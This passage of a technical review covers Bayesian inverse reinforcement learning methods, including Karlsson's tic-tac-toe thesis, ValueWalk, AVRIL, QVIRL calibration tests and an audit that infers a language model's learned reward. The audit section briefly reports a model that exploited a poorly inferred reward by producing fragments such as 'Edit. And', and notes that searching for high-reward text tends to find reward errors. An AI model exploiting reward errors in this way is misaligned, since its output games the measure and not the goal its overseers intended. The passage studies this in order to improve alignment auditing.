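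The missing normaliser is a more specific explanation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reward function can have higher Q* values than the one that gives 1 everywhere. With a uniform prior, this constant reward therefore has the highest posterior density, or ties for it, whatever the demonstrator does. In the two-room flat with γ = 0.9, when the agent moves right and then stays twice, the summed Q* is 29 for a reward of 1 in the right room and 30 for a reward of 1 in both. Longer demonstrations add more terms to the sum, so they more strongly favour high rewards wherever the agent goes, including places it enters by mistake. The posterior mean may still rank the states correctly, but the likelihood is a poor basis for ranking them.

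Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis combined Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood with an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings sampler instead of the original grid walk, after preliminary tests found no benefit from the grid. On Ramachandran's advice, they started the sampler from the linear-programming solution, and other starting points generally gave worse results. The sampler may therefore not have converged, because a converged walk should no longer depend on where it started. They report checking that 10,000 draws were enough for this method too, but that is hard to reconcile with its sensitivity to the starting point.

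Ramachandran and Amir's own results were much better. They used random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated demonstrators that had either learned a good but not optimal policy or maximised their reward over a limited number of future steps. PolicyWalk recovered the true reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's method and produced policies with lower loss. But they did not compare it with a softmax model that divides by the sum over actions, so we cannot tell from their results whether the missing normaliser does harm.

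### Learning from several tasks

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also tested whether demonstrations of one task help to infer the rewards of related tasks. They drew the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution at random, then drew each task's reward from that distribution. A softmax demonstrator with c between 2 and 8 demonstrated each task for 50 steps. They compared a multitask sampler, which infers the shared distribution, with a "flat" sampler, which keeps a fixed prior, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

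With 20 tasks, the flat sampler produced better policies than the demonstrator's, and the multitask sampler's policies were better still. At c = 8, the improvement grew with the number of tasks, which suggests that the sampler was learning the shared distribution. The tasks came from the kind of hierarchical model that the sampler assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the sampler would help with tasks that don't fit that model.

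Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf attribute the multitask results to MRP-MC in the text but to the Metropolis-Hastings version in the figure caption. The caption is more plausible, because 20 demonstrations would leave MRP-MC with almost all its weight on one round. Neither is the policy-first estimator, which they tested only on the chain. Their results therefore don't show how that estimator performs on larger problems, in mazes, or against PolicyWalk on random tasks.

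### Good policies and accurate posteriors

All the scores in the two 2011 papers measure the final policy, so they do not show whether the posterior is calibrated, for example whether statements with a posterior probability of 70% are true about 70% of the time.

A sampler could estimate the inverse temperature c badly and still recommend an excellent policy, because the policy depends only on the inferred reward. The gamma prior used for the random problems and mazes has a mean of 1 and gives values above 20 a probability of about two in a billion. The largest of 10,000 proposals from this prior is about 10 on average. A Metropolis-Hastings walk with these proposals would almost never reach c = 20, the top of the range in the draft's figures, and would make a nearly perfect demonstrator appear much noisier.

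Ramachandran and Amir had checked the posterior more directly in 2007. For a problem with 16 states, they collected randomly generated rewards that had led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and plotted them beside samples from PolicyWalk. The two sets of points looked similar, but the comparison was only visual and showed the rewards of only two states. In their 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues test the accuracy and calibration of their approximate posterior against high-quality MCMC samples in random gridworlds.

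The simulated environments of 2011 could have been used for a calibration test, because the true rewards were known. For the softmax samplers, one could draw many rewards and inverse temperatures from the prior, simulate a demonstration for each, and check whether the true reward falls within the posterior's 70% credible region in about 70% of cases. The policy-first estimator needs a different procedure because its prior over rewards is not simply λ. One would draw a policy from the policy prior and a tolerance from β, then a reward compatible with both, and finally a demonstration from the policy. Passing would show that the code and the number of samples are adequate. Repeating the test with softmax demonstrators would then show how much calibration worsens when demonstrators don't behave as the model assumes.

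## A 2014 test on random problems and tic-tac-toe

Karlsson wrote the thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, with Dimitrakakis as examiner, and tried to extend the policy-first estimator to board games. Many games have large records of expert play, but chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, too many to compute a policy's value in each one. Karlsson replaced several exact steps of the estimator with approximations and tested the result on small random problems and tic-tac-toe.

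### Computing losses from samples

A demonstration visits only a small part of a large game, and the data change the policy posterior only in the states visited. Karlsson therefore computes each expert's losses only over the states in that expert's demonstrations. This largely removes the bias against the true reward in the earlier corridor example. After 98 observed steps of staying in the corridor, the posterior mean policy with α = 1 still enters the side room 1% of the time and acts at random once inside. Its loss under the true reward is 2.26 over both the corridor and the side room, but 0.27 over the corridor alone. With κ = 1, leaving out the side room raises the true reward's probability against its rival from 0.06 to 0.42, and a longer demonstration would bring it close to 0.5.

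Karlsson also replaced the largest gap with the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, because this made the algorithm's behaviour easier to observe. Karlsson reports that the choice of norm had a large effect on the loss matrix. But the ℓ₂ norm grows with the number of states. A policy that falls 0.01 short in every state has a loss of 0.02 over 4 visited states and 0.2 over 400. At κ = 10, the tolerance exceeds the smaller loss with probability 0.82 and the larger with probability 0.14. Equally good play can therefore look much worse when a demonstration covers more states, unless one divides the norm by the square root of the number of states.

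To estimate the values themselves, Karlsson used two methods that Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) introduced in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration*. LSTDQ estimates the action values of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features, φ(s, a)ᵀw. Ideally, the value of each state and action would equal the reward plus γ times the value of the policy's next action. A few weights can't usually achieve this everywhere. LSTDQ instead finds weights that stay the same when one applies the recursion and then fits the features to the result by least squares. These weights solve Aw = b, where

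A = Σ φ(s, a) [φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π(s′))]ᵀ

b = Σ φ(s, a) ρ(s′)

The sums run over sampled transitions from s to s′, and ρ(s′) is the candidate reward for s′. The 13 features give 13 equations, however many states the game has. As in the exact calculation, each policy needs only one factorisation of A, which can be reused for every candidate reward.

LSPI is a form of policy iteration that uses LSTDQ to evaluate each policy and stops when the weights converge. Every iteration can reuse the same transitions if they cover the states and actions well enough. Karlsson used LSPI to estimate the optimal values under each candidate reward.

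These methods are better suited to choosing actions than to measuring losses. Lagoudakis and Parr ran LSPI on a four-state chain with 50 sampled transitions, and it found the optimal policy even though its value estimates were well off. Such errors don't matter if one only needs the best action, but a loss is the difference between two value estimates, so the errors directly affect the reward probabilities. The general guarantee for LSPI is also loose. If every evaluation is accurate to within e, the action values are eventually within 2γe/(1 − γ)² of optimal. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 180, so an evaluation error of 0.001 could grow to 0.18, which is larger than the losses of roughly 0.15 or less in Karlsson's plots for the first random problems.

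The remaining change saves memory without adding any error. The program stores action counts only for the states in the demonstrations. It draws a sampled policy's action probabilities in a state when a calculation first needs them, then keeps them. This works because the action probabilities are independent across states under the Dirichlet posterior. Karlsson recommended replacing the Dirichlet prior with a policy prior based on features, so that the estimator could generalise between similar positions.

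### Candidate rewards from random playouts

The estimator needs a finite list of candidate rewards, and most arbitrary rewards are useless in a game. Karlsson first drew the feature weights from a Dirichlet distribution, as in the random problems, but the resulting rewards had little to do with playing the game. Rewarding a single feature also failed. For example, an agent rewarded only for lines containing exactly one of its symbols avoids adding a second symbol to a line.

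The method that worked starts from values and derives rewards from them:

```
for each candidate reward:
    play 10 games with random moves
    for each position and move in these games:
        play one more random game from there
        use its result (1, 0 or −1) as the estimated value
    subtract the discounted value of the next step
    from each value to obtain a target reward
    fit the feature weights to the target rewards by least squares
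```

A single random game gives a very noisy estimate, so each pass produces a different reward. To justify using only one game per value, Karlsson cites *Coherent Inference on Optimal Play in Game Trees* (Hennig, Stern and Graepel, 2010) and the assumption that positions with similar outcomes lie close together. However, Hennig and colleagues model a position's value under random play separately from its value under optimal play. The thesis uses the random results directly as approximate values.

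A more serious limitation is that the results of the random games are real wins and losses, so the candidates contain information about the true goal before the estimator receives any expert data. Karlsson found that with optimal experts, a little data was enough to infer an optimal policy, because some candidates already explained the real game well. He switched to imperfect experts partly to make the test harder. This source of candidates would not exist in an application where nobody knows the goal.

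In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate reward functions as code and improves them by evolutionary search, guided by the expert's trajectories. The search can keep producing better candidates, whereas Karlsson's list is fixed from the start. But giving GRACE's candidates equal weights in the 2011 estimator would count the demonstrations twice, once in generating the candidates and again in the policy posterior.

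### Five experts on random problems

The random problems had 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9. Karlsson drew each action's transition probabilities, the true reward and the candidate rewards from uniform Dirichlet distributions. The estimator used 30 sampled policies and an optimality prior with rate 10, which gives the tolerance about a 39% chance of being below 0.05.

This experiment hardly tested the restriction to visited states or the use of a few features in place of a full table. Every action could lead to any state, so a long demonstration would soon visit all 20 states. The features of an action were its transition probabilities, and a weighted sum of these can represent any policy's action values exactly.

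Five simulated experts shared the same reward and followed softmax policies with inverse temperatures c of 1,000, 200, 100, 67 and 50. The policies ranged from nearly optimal at c = 1,000 to close to random at c = 50. c is much higher here than in the two-room flat because the rewards of the random problems add up to one across 20 states, so different actions have very similar values, and even c = 50 leaves a lot of noise.

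With 20 candidate rewards, the losses of the inferred policies stopped improving early, even as the demonstrations grew to 2,000 steps. Losses were lower with 60 candidates, but 120 made no further difference. Averaging the five inferred rewards did not beat the best individual one, although an average can in principle be closer to the true reward than any of the candidates in it. Karlsson concluded that the best candidate on the list seemed to limit performance.

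Sixty candidates may have been too few, even though using 120 brought no improvement. Twenty rewards that add up to one can vary in 19 dimensions, so the distance from the true reward to the nearest of N random candidates shrinks roughly as N^(−1/19). Going from 60 to 120 candidates reduces that distance by about 4%, which would be hard to see in a plot. Halving it would take about 500,000 times as many candidates.

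Karlsson then gave each expert a different reward by adding independent Gaussian noise to the true reward of every state. With 10 sampled policies and 20 candidates, the average of the inferred rewards led to a policy with a lower loss under the true reward than any of the five experts. Averaging should cancel out the experts' biases, but only if their rewards are centred on the true one.

The reported noise is so large that this result is hard to interpret. The noise had a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4), while the true rewards averaged 0.05 and varied by about that much. Even a perfect average of the five experts' rewards would have a correlation of only about 0.05 with the true reward. With a signal this weak, the improvement in the one example the thesis plots could easily be due to chance.

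### Tic-tac-toe with handicapped experts

Tic-tac-toe has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 board configurations, many of them illegal. Karlsson modelled the game from the point of view of player X, with a randomly moving opponent as part of the environment. Each player had six features:

- lines containing exactly one of the player's symbols and nothing else
- lines containing exactly two
- completed lines of three
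- empty squares where at least two of the player's one-symbol lines cross
- occupied corners
- forks, computed as the number of two-symbol lines minus one

The thirteenth feature recorded who held the centre. Karlsson checked LSTDQ and LSPI by using 5,000 random games to compare the value weights of a known optimal strategy with those of the policy LSPI found. Most of the weights were similar, including 0.879 and 0.884 for completing a line. The weights for an opponent's fork differed more, at −0.921 and −1.434, and Karlsson didn't investigate why.

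Karlsson also simulated the three experts, by generating one reward with the playout method and setting some of its weights to zero for each expert to represent missing knowledge. All three experts valued the centre and two valued corners. Each of the other features mattered to only one expert, except completed lines, which mattered to none. An expert could therefore play well up to the last move but complete a winning line only by chance.

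The estimator had 60 candidate rewards. Karlsson tested the inferred policies against an opponent that moved at random unless it could win immediately, and scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In both runs shown, the policy for the average of the three inferred rewards could outscore the policies inferred from each expert alone. In the second run, nearly all the scores were between 0.86 and 0.96, so the advantage was small.

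Averaging was likely to help because the experts had complementary knowledge, but it cannot fully explain the combined policy. The exact average of the experts' rewards would give completed lines no weight and would reduce features known to only one expert to a third of their weight. Any inferred preference for completing a line must have come from the candidates, whose weights Karlsson had not set to zero. A useful control would have been to average all 60 candidates without any demonstrations and see how well the resulting policy played.

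While constructing the experts, Karlsson also found that adding two rewards with no features in common sometimes led to worse play than using either reward alone. The intersection method of Kim and colleagues avoids averaging, but it assumes that all experts have the same reward, whereas the experts in the thesis had different ones.

A program could have solved this version of tic-tac-toe exactly. With at most nine moves and eight replies in each position, one sweep of value iteration takes about 1.4 million steps, and X makes at most five moves per game. Comparing the exact and approximate loss matrices would have shown how much error LSTDQ and LSPI introduced. The thesis doesn't report this comparison, even for the 20-state problems.

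### Choosing a single reward instead

Karlsson wrote that enumerating candidate rewards, and repeatedly calculating values as this requires, would likely be an obstacle in larger problems, and suggested computing the posterior from a parameterised reward instead. A year earlier, in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) had avoided the enumeration by searching for the single most probable set of parameters rather than the full posterior. This also let them handle environments with unknown transition probabilities.

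Their version of the policy-first model represents the optimal action values as Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw and the demonstrator as a softmax policy with those values. With a uniform prior, the most probable weights maximise

Σ over t of [c Q(sₜ, aₜ) − ln Σ exp(c Q(sₜ, b))]

where the inner sum runs over actions b. This function has no local maxima below the global one, so a standard optimiser works well. It is the same calculation as multinomial logistic regression, with the demonstrator's action as the outcome to predict. Very little of the 2011 estimator remains, since there is no loss matrix, no threshold ε and no optimality prior. There isn't an explicit reward either, only action values, and deriving a reward from them would require the transition probabilities.

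Their other model keeps the reward. It applies LSTDQ to the demonstrations to build a fixed matrix that converts reward weights into value weights, then maximises the same function. The matrix describes the values of the demonstrator's policy, which are close to the optimal values only if the demonstrator is good.

Both models did well in tests with 10 to 10,000 demonstrated episodes. Over 200 runs of blackjack, they matched the optimal policy and took much less computing time than the alternatives. On a 32 × 32 grid, the policy-first version slightly outperformed every other method when data were scarce. In tic-tac-toe, the demonstrator played a strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent. Policies from both models did better than the demonstrator against a random opponent and still never lost to a perfect one.

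Tossou and Dimitrakakis also tried the other models from the two 2011 papers, but they plot only the single-task softmax sampler of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis. They mention the other models only in a footnote, where they report that this sampler gave the best results of these models in the domains they tested. This suggests that the original policy-first estimator had no advantage in these larger problems, although they give no numbers to show how far behind it was.

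The change of model matters because the most probable reward under the 2011 posterior may be one that makes the agent indifferent, as in the two-state problem. The softmax likelihood avoids this, but with a uniform prior it can leave the scale of the values undetermined.

A point estimate may lose little when the goal is to learn a good policy. Choi and Kim compared the most probable reward with the posterior mean from Ramachandran and Amir's method on gridworlds with 576 or 1,024 states. When both used the true Gaussian prior, the most probable reward gave better policies in all four settings where the sampler produced results. With a uniform prior, it gave better policies in three of the four settings, but its reward weights were further from the true weights in all four.

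A point estimate does not show which other rewards remain plausible. Bajgar and colleagues use the full posterior to choose which demonstrations to request next, and note that it can also help in designing policies that do well across the remaining rewards. In Karlsson's tic-tac-toe experiment, a posterior could in principle have shown that the demonstrations gave no information about the value of completing a line. However, the thesis reduced each expert's posterior to its mean before combining them, so this uncertainty did not affect the final policy.

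## Methods that avoid planning for every candidate reward

Tossou and Dimitrakakis avoided enumerating rewards by searching for a single best estimate. Other methods keep a distribution over rewards without planning for each one. Most of them work directly with the optimal action values, Q*, because deriving a reward from Q* takes much less computation than deriving Q* from a reward.

### Sampling action values instead of rewards

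ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues published in 2024, is an MCMC sampler whose random walk moves through possible values of Q*. By definition, the optimal value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state. Rearranging this gives the inverse Bellman equation:

ρ(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) max over b of Q*(s′, b)

The sum runs over next states s′, and b ranges over the actions available in s′. Computing the reward from Q* takes one pass through the states and actions, whereas finding Q* from the reward requires planning because the unknown Q* appears on both sides of the equation.

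Suppose the sampler proposes the four action values below for the earlier two-state problem, with γ = 0.5. The highest value is 2 in state A and 1 in state B.

| Action | Proposed Q* | Best value in next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 2 | 2 | 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Move from A to B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| Move from B to A | 1 | 2 | 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 |
| Stay in B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 |

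The result is ρ₁, the strong preference for A. The same four action values also give the softmax probabilities, so the sampler can compute both the prior and the likelihood without planning. If the next proposal raises the value of staying in B to 1.2, staying becomes the best action there, and the four rewards become 1, 0.9, 0 and 0.6. Any four numbers are the optimal action values for exactly one reward.

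ValueWalk can get a reward from a sampled Q* without the list of candidates, base measure or tolerance that the 2011 estimator needs to get one from a sampled policy. However, ValueWalk returns to the softmax model and treats the inverse temperature c as known.

Since the prior is a density over rewards and the walk takes place in the space of Q*, the sampler has to correct for how the conversion stretches or shrinks volumes:

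p(Q*) = p(ρ) × det(I − γP)

P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the optimal policy for the proposed Q*. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference in practice. In the two-state problem, however, the determinant is 0.25 for "always stay" and 0.5 for "go to A", so leaving it out would double the odds of rewards that favour "always stay" relative to those that favour "go to A".

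Experiments on small grids with one unknown reward per state compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk, which plans again whenever the optimal policy changes. PolicyWalk was also run with ValueWalk's Hamiltonian proposals, to separate the effect of working with Q* from the effect of better proposals. The table shows how many seconds each sampler took to gain as much information as one independent draw.

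| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of about 13, and working with Q* accounts for the remaining factor of 24. On the nine-state grid, the samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly in statistical tests, as expected if both had converged to the same posterior.

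The same trick would do little for the 2011 estimator, which spends most of its computation on evaluating policies, not on planning.

For continuous states, ValueWalk represents Q* with a small neural network, samples the network's parameters and computes rewards at a chosen set of points. This version has no determinant, so the way the network represents Q* also affects the posterior. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours, while an older method, AVRIL, took 1 to 5 minutes.

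### Planning in advance

Another option is to solve a set of planning problems once and reuse the results. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose a set of training rewards, compute an optimal policy for each and record the states and actions that result. They then estimate the likelihood of a new reward from the behaviour of agents with similar rewards:

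P(s, a | ρ) ≈ Σ wⱼ(ρ) K((s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ))

The sum runs over the recorded steps j. The function K is larger when a recorded state and action are closer to the observed ones. The weights wⱼ add up to one and are larger when the training reward is closer to ρ. An MCMC sampler can use this estimate for any number of rewards without further planning.

On a grid with 16 states, the method found better rewards than Ramachandran and Amir's sampler for the same number of planning solutions. With 25 unknown rewards, some of its estimates were notably wrong. A fixed number of training rewards covers the reward space more thinly as the dimension grows, as does the 2011 estimator's list of candidates. Mandyam and colleagues handled larger problems by reducing the reward to two or three feature weights.

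They also object in principle to likelihoods based on Q*, arguing that these can cause irrational updates in which weaker evidence for a hypothesis makes it more probable. However, their counterexample contains an arithmetic error. They calculate e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) as 0.387 and conclude that this is too high compared with 0.378. The correct value is 0.269, so the example satisfies the condition it was meant to violate.

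### Variational inference and AVRIL

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It can't be computed directly because the posterior contains the intractable P(D), but the following identity avoids the problem:

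ln P(D) = [average of ln P(D | ρ) under q − KL(q, prior)] + KL(q, posterior)

The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so maximising the part in square brackets, called the evidence lower bound, minimises the last term. The bound's first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and its second penalises departures from the prior. The method is fast when the gradient is easy to compute, but the chosen family of distributions limits its accuracy.

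The remaining obstacle is that the likelihood depends on Q*, which would normally require planning for every reward drawn from q. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with AVRIL, which trains two neural networks together. One network outputs a mean and variance for the reward, and these define q. The other outputs a single set of action values Q. For each observed step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), AVRIL maximises

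ln π(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + ω ln q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

Here π is the softmax policy for Q. The last term keeps the two networks consistent by making the reward implied by Q probable under q, and ω controls how strongly it does so.

Chan and van der Schaar call the step "theoretically suspect", because one set of action values can't represent a whole distribution over rewards. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean zero, and Q is fixed and implies a reward of zero for some state and action. The last two terms are then largest when the variance of q is 1 − ω times the prior variance, so q keeps 90% of the prior variance at ω = 0.1 and none at ω = 1. The width of the distribution therefore depends on the user's choice of ω. The number of observations has no effect, because each repetition adds another copy of both terms.

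Bajgar and colleagues saw similar behaviour on a nine-state grid, using a version of AVRIL that was given the transition probabilities. The posterior was essentially the prior with ω at 0.1, but its standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine states when ω was raised to 0.5.

Chan and van der Schaar mostly tested AVRIL's policies. In intensive-care records, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods they tried. Their main check on the posterior was a picture of a small grid, where the posterior's standard deviation was higher in places the expert rarely visited. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the standard deviations are the right size.

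### QVIRL: a Gaussian distribution over Q*

QVIRL (Bajgar and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning Conference, August 2026) combines variational inference with ValueWalk's approach of computing rewards from action values. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the optimal action values, Q*, and derives the distribution over rewards from the inverse Bellman equation. The Gaussian includes correlations between action values, which matter because adding the same amount to every action value in a state doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Demonstrations can therefore determine the differences between action values while leaving their overall level uncertain.

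The method needs several approximations. The inverse Bellman equation contains the largest action value in the next state, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses Clark's 1961 method, which takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two independent action values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83. A simpler option is to use the distribution of the action with the highest mean. In this example, that would give the next state a mean value of 0 and overestimate the reward by 0.51 at γ = 0.9.

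Another approximation concerns the likelihood. When Q* is uncertain, the probability of an action is the average of the softmax over the Gaussian, which has no exact formula. For two actions, QVIRL uses

π(a | s) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−cm / √(1 + 3c²v/π²)))

where m and v are the mean and variance of the difference between the action values, and the π inside the square root is the number 3.14. With c = 2 and a known difference of 1, the better action has probability 0.881. If the difference has a variance of 1, the probability falls to 0.793.

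QVIRL also takes the logarithm after this averaging, whereas the evidence lower bound takes it before. Taking it after can leave too much uncertainty. Suppose a demonstrator with c = 2 chooses each of two actions 50 times in the same state. The exact posterior would put the difference between the actions' values close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. In QVIRL's objective, a mean difference of zero gives each action a probability of 0.5 whatever the variance, so these 100 observations do not reduce the variance.

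The true posterior may not be Gaussian. Some of the distributions ValueWalk sampled on the nine-state grid were clearly skewed, and Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL matched the distribution of state values better than the distribution of rewards. In continuous environments, QVIRL also needs a hand-chosen weight on the KL term.

### Testing whether the posterior is calibrated

Bajgar and colleagues tested calibration on 100 random 8 × 8 grids by checking how often each method's 90% intervals contained the true reward. They drew the reward in each state from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, which they also used as the prior. A softmax demonstrator with c = 2 provided five demonstrations of at most five steps per grid. They used ValueWalk to draw 5,000 reference samples from the exact posterior, and tuned AVRIL's ω on separate grids to bring its posterior as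 close as possible to the reference.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

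The distance is how far, on average, one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. The returns are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy for the true reward gets 100.

AVRIL is badly overconfident, since almost half of the true rewards fall outside its 90% intervals. QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward about as often as they should.

Coverage alone is a weak test, however. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have 90% coverage, because the true rewards came from that prior. Its average log density would be −2.52. QVIRL and ValueWalk improve on this by only 0.08 and 0.09 per state, because a few short demonstrations provide little information about most of the 64 states. AVRIL's density is far below that of the prior, so its posterior is worse than the prior for estimating rewards.

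Even so, these measurements test the posterior more directly than the policy losses in the 2011 experiments. A policy computed from the mean reward doesn't depend on the posterior's spread, so doubling the width of every interval would leave the policy and its return unchanged, although the stated uncertainty would be wrong. The mean can also be wrong without changing the policy, as long as the same actions remain best.

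The test also favoured the methods, because the prior and the value of c were both correct. In a separate experiment, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL incorrect values of c and found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. But they measured how well QVIRL predicted the best action, not how often its intervals contained the true reward.

They then applied QVIRL to two Atari games, using 20 demonstrations and only the screen images as input. They compared it with IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns one set of action values, and with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

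| | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log-likelihood, Pong | Log-likelihood, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.09 | −5.19 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.43 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.79 | −18.62 |
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.81 | −18.67 |

The log-likelihoods measure how well each method predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations. In Space Invaders, AVRIL's game score was close to QVIRL's, but its predictions were much worse. Part of QVIRL's advantage may come from averaging over its uncertainty, which makes its predictions less extreme. No exact posterior is available for these games, so the results don't show whether QVIRL's reward intervals are calibrated there.

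### Inferring a language model's reward from pairs of texts

Similar variational methods have also been applied to language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL's objective to them. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model to investigate the preferences a language model learned in training. It treats a prompt as the state and the whole completion as one action, after which the episode ends. Because there are no later states, the value of a completion is just its reward, and the method needs neither planning nor the inverse Bellman equation.

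They represent each completion o by a list of numbers φ(o) taken from inside a language model, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum, θ · φ(o). The unknowns are the weights θ. For each prompt, they collect a completion o⁺ from a model with additional training and a completion o⁻ from the original model. The likelihood of the pair is

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

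This is the softmax policy with two actions and inverse temperature α. At α = 1, the completion whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.731.

Nobody chose between the two completions, but the formula can still be justified here. The additional training maximises reward minus b times the KL divergence from the original model. The optimal policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each completion by exp(reward/b), then normalises. If someone has one completion from each model and must work out which is which, Bayes' rule gives exactly the formula above, with α = 1/b. Real training only approximates this optimal policy.

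The audit has three stages:

1. Fit a Gaussian posterior over the weights by variational inference, treating the weights as independent.
2. Examine the uncertainty. Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five rounds, use each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and measure how much the posterior narrows. They also check whether the reward becomes more uncertain on unusual inputs.
3. Train the original model on the posterior mean reward, and compare the result with training on the true reward.

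The true reward in the main experiment was the output of a toxicity classifier. The inferred reward ranked the trained model's completion above the original's in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters, and 77% for one with 8 billion. In a second experiment, with helpfulness as the reward, it did so in 72.5% and 72.9% of pairs. Training the smaller model on the inferred toxicity reward reduced toxic output about as much as training on the true one. The model trained on the posterior from the first round alone learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", whereas the models trained on later rounds wrote fluent text.

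### What the audit's uncertainty measures

Under this likelihood, an additional pair can never make the best-fitting Gaussian wider, whichever completion is labeled "preferred". Random labels would also make it narrower. Bou and colleagues take the narrowing of the posterior as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous, but it shows only that the model has processed more data, not that the inferred reward is correct.

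The log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, a measure of the posterior's volume, was −196 after single-round inference and −897 after five rounds. This measure sums over all the weights, so a large difference can reflect a small change in each one. If there are 2,048 weights, the width of the model's internal representation, the typical standard deviation fell by about 16%. If both runs used the same pairs, exact Bayesian inference would give the same posterior for both, and the difference would come from the approximation or the optimisation.

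Treating correlated weights as independent makes the posterior too narrow. If two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the best independent Gaussian has only 19% of the correct variance for each weight.

The uncertainty was more useful for detecting unusual inputs. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected completions. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a random affected completion above a random unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance. The variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, the mean reward 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier at most 0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a completion's distance from the training data. Such a correlation largely follows from the model, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the square of the features. A detector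 that measured only how unusual the features are might do as well without inferring a reward.

Bou and colleagues report good calibration for predictions about texts and pairs of texts, but not for intervals for the weights. There may be no true weights to compare such intervals with, since the classifier's output need not be a weighted sum of these features. The pairwise results are also hard to reconcile. A prediction on the wrong side of 50% has a squared error of at least 0.25, so getting a quarter of the pairs wrong should give an average squared error of at least 0.06, but the reported average for the smaller model is 0.053. The probabilities may have gone through a separate rescaling step that the accuracy figure leaves out.

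They acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour, that a classifier is only a stand-in for human judgement, and that their models were small to medium-sized.

### Why there is no loss matrix for a language model

The 2011 estimator could not replace the first stage of this audit, because computing each entry in a loss matrix requires the optimal value under a candidate reward. Here, that means finding the best of all possible completions. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are roughly 10¹⁰² completions of 20 tokens. The policy loss also takes the largest gap over all states, which here are all possible prompts.

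The policy posterior would also fail. With a separate Dirichlet prior for each prompt, observing one completion would barely change the probabilities of other completions of that prompt and would provide no information about other prompts.

The value of an existing policy is easier to estimate. One can sample completions for a prompt, average their features and multiply the average by each candidate reward's weights. One could compare the policy with the best completion in a large sample, but this would underestimate the loss whenever a better completion exists outside the sample. Searching harder for high-reward completions might mostly find text that exploits errors in the inferred reward, like the fragments from the first round.

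## Using sampled rewards to bound how much a policy loses

Before someone uses a policy learned from demonstrations, they may want to know how badly it could perform under the demonstrator's unknown reward. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) draw rewards from the posterior, compute the policy's loss under each, and report a bound that the loss is unlikely to exceed. Their example is a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. If the bound is too high, the robot needs more demonstrations before it lifts patients.

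### One policy and many rewards

The method takes any policy π, whether or not it came from the demonstrations:

```
draw N rewards from the posterior by MCMC
for each reward i:
    Z(i) = optimal value − value of π under reward i,
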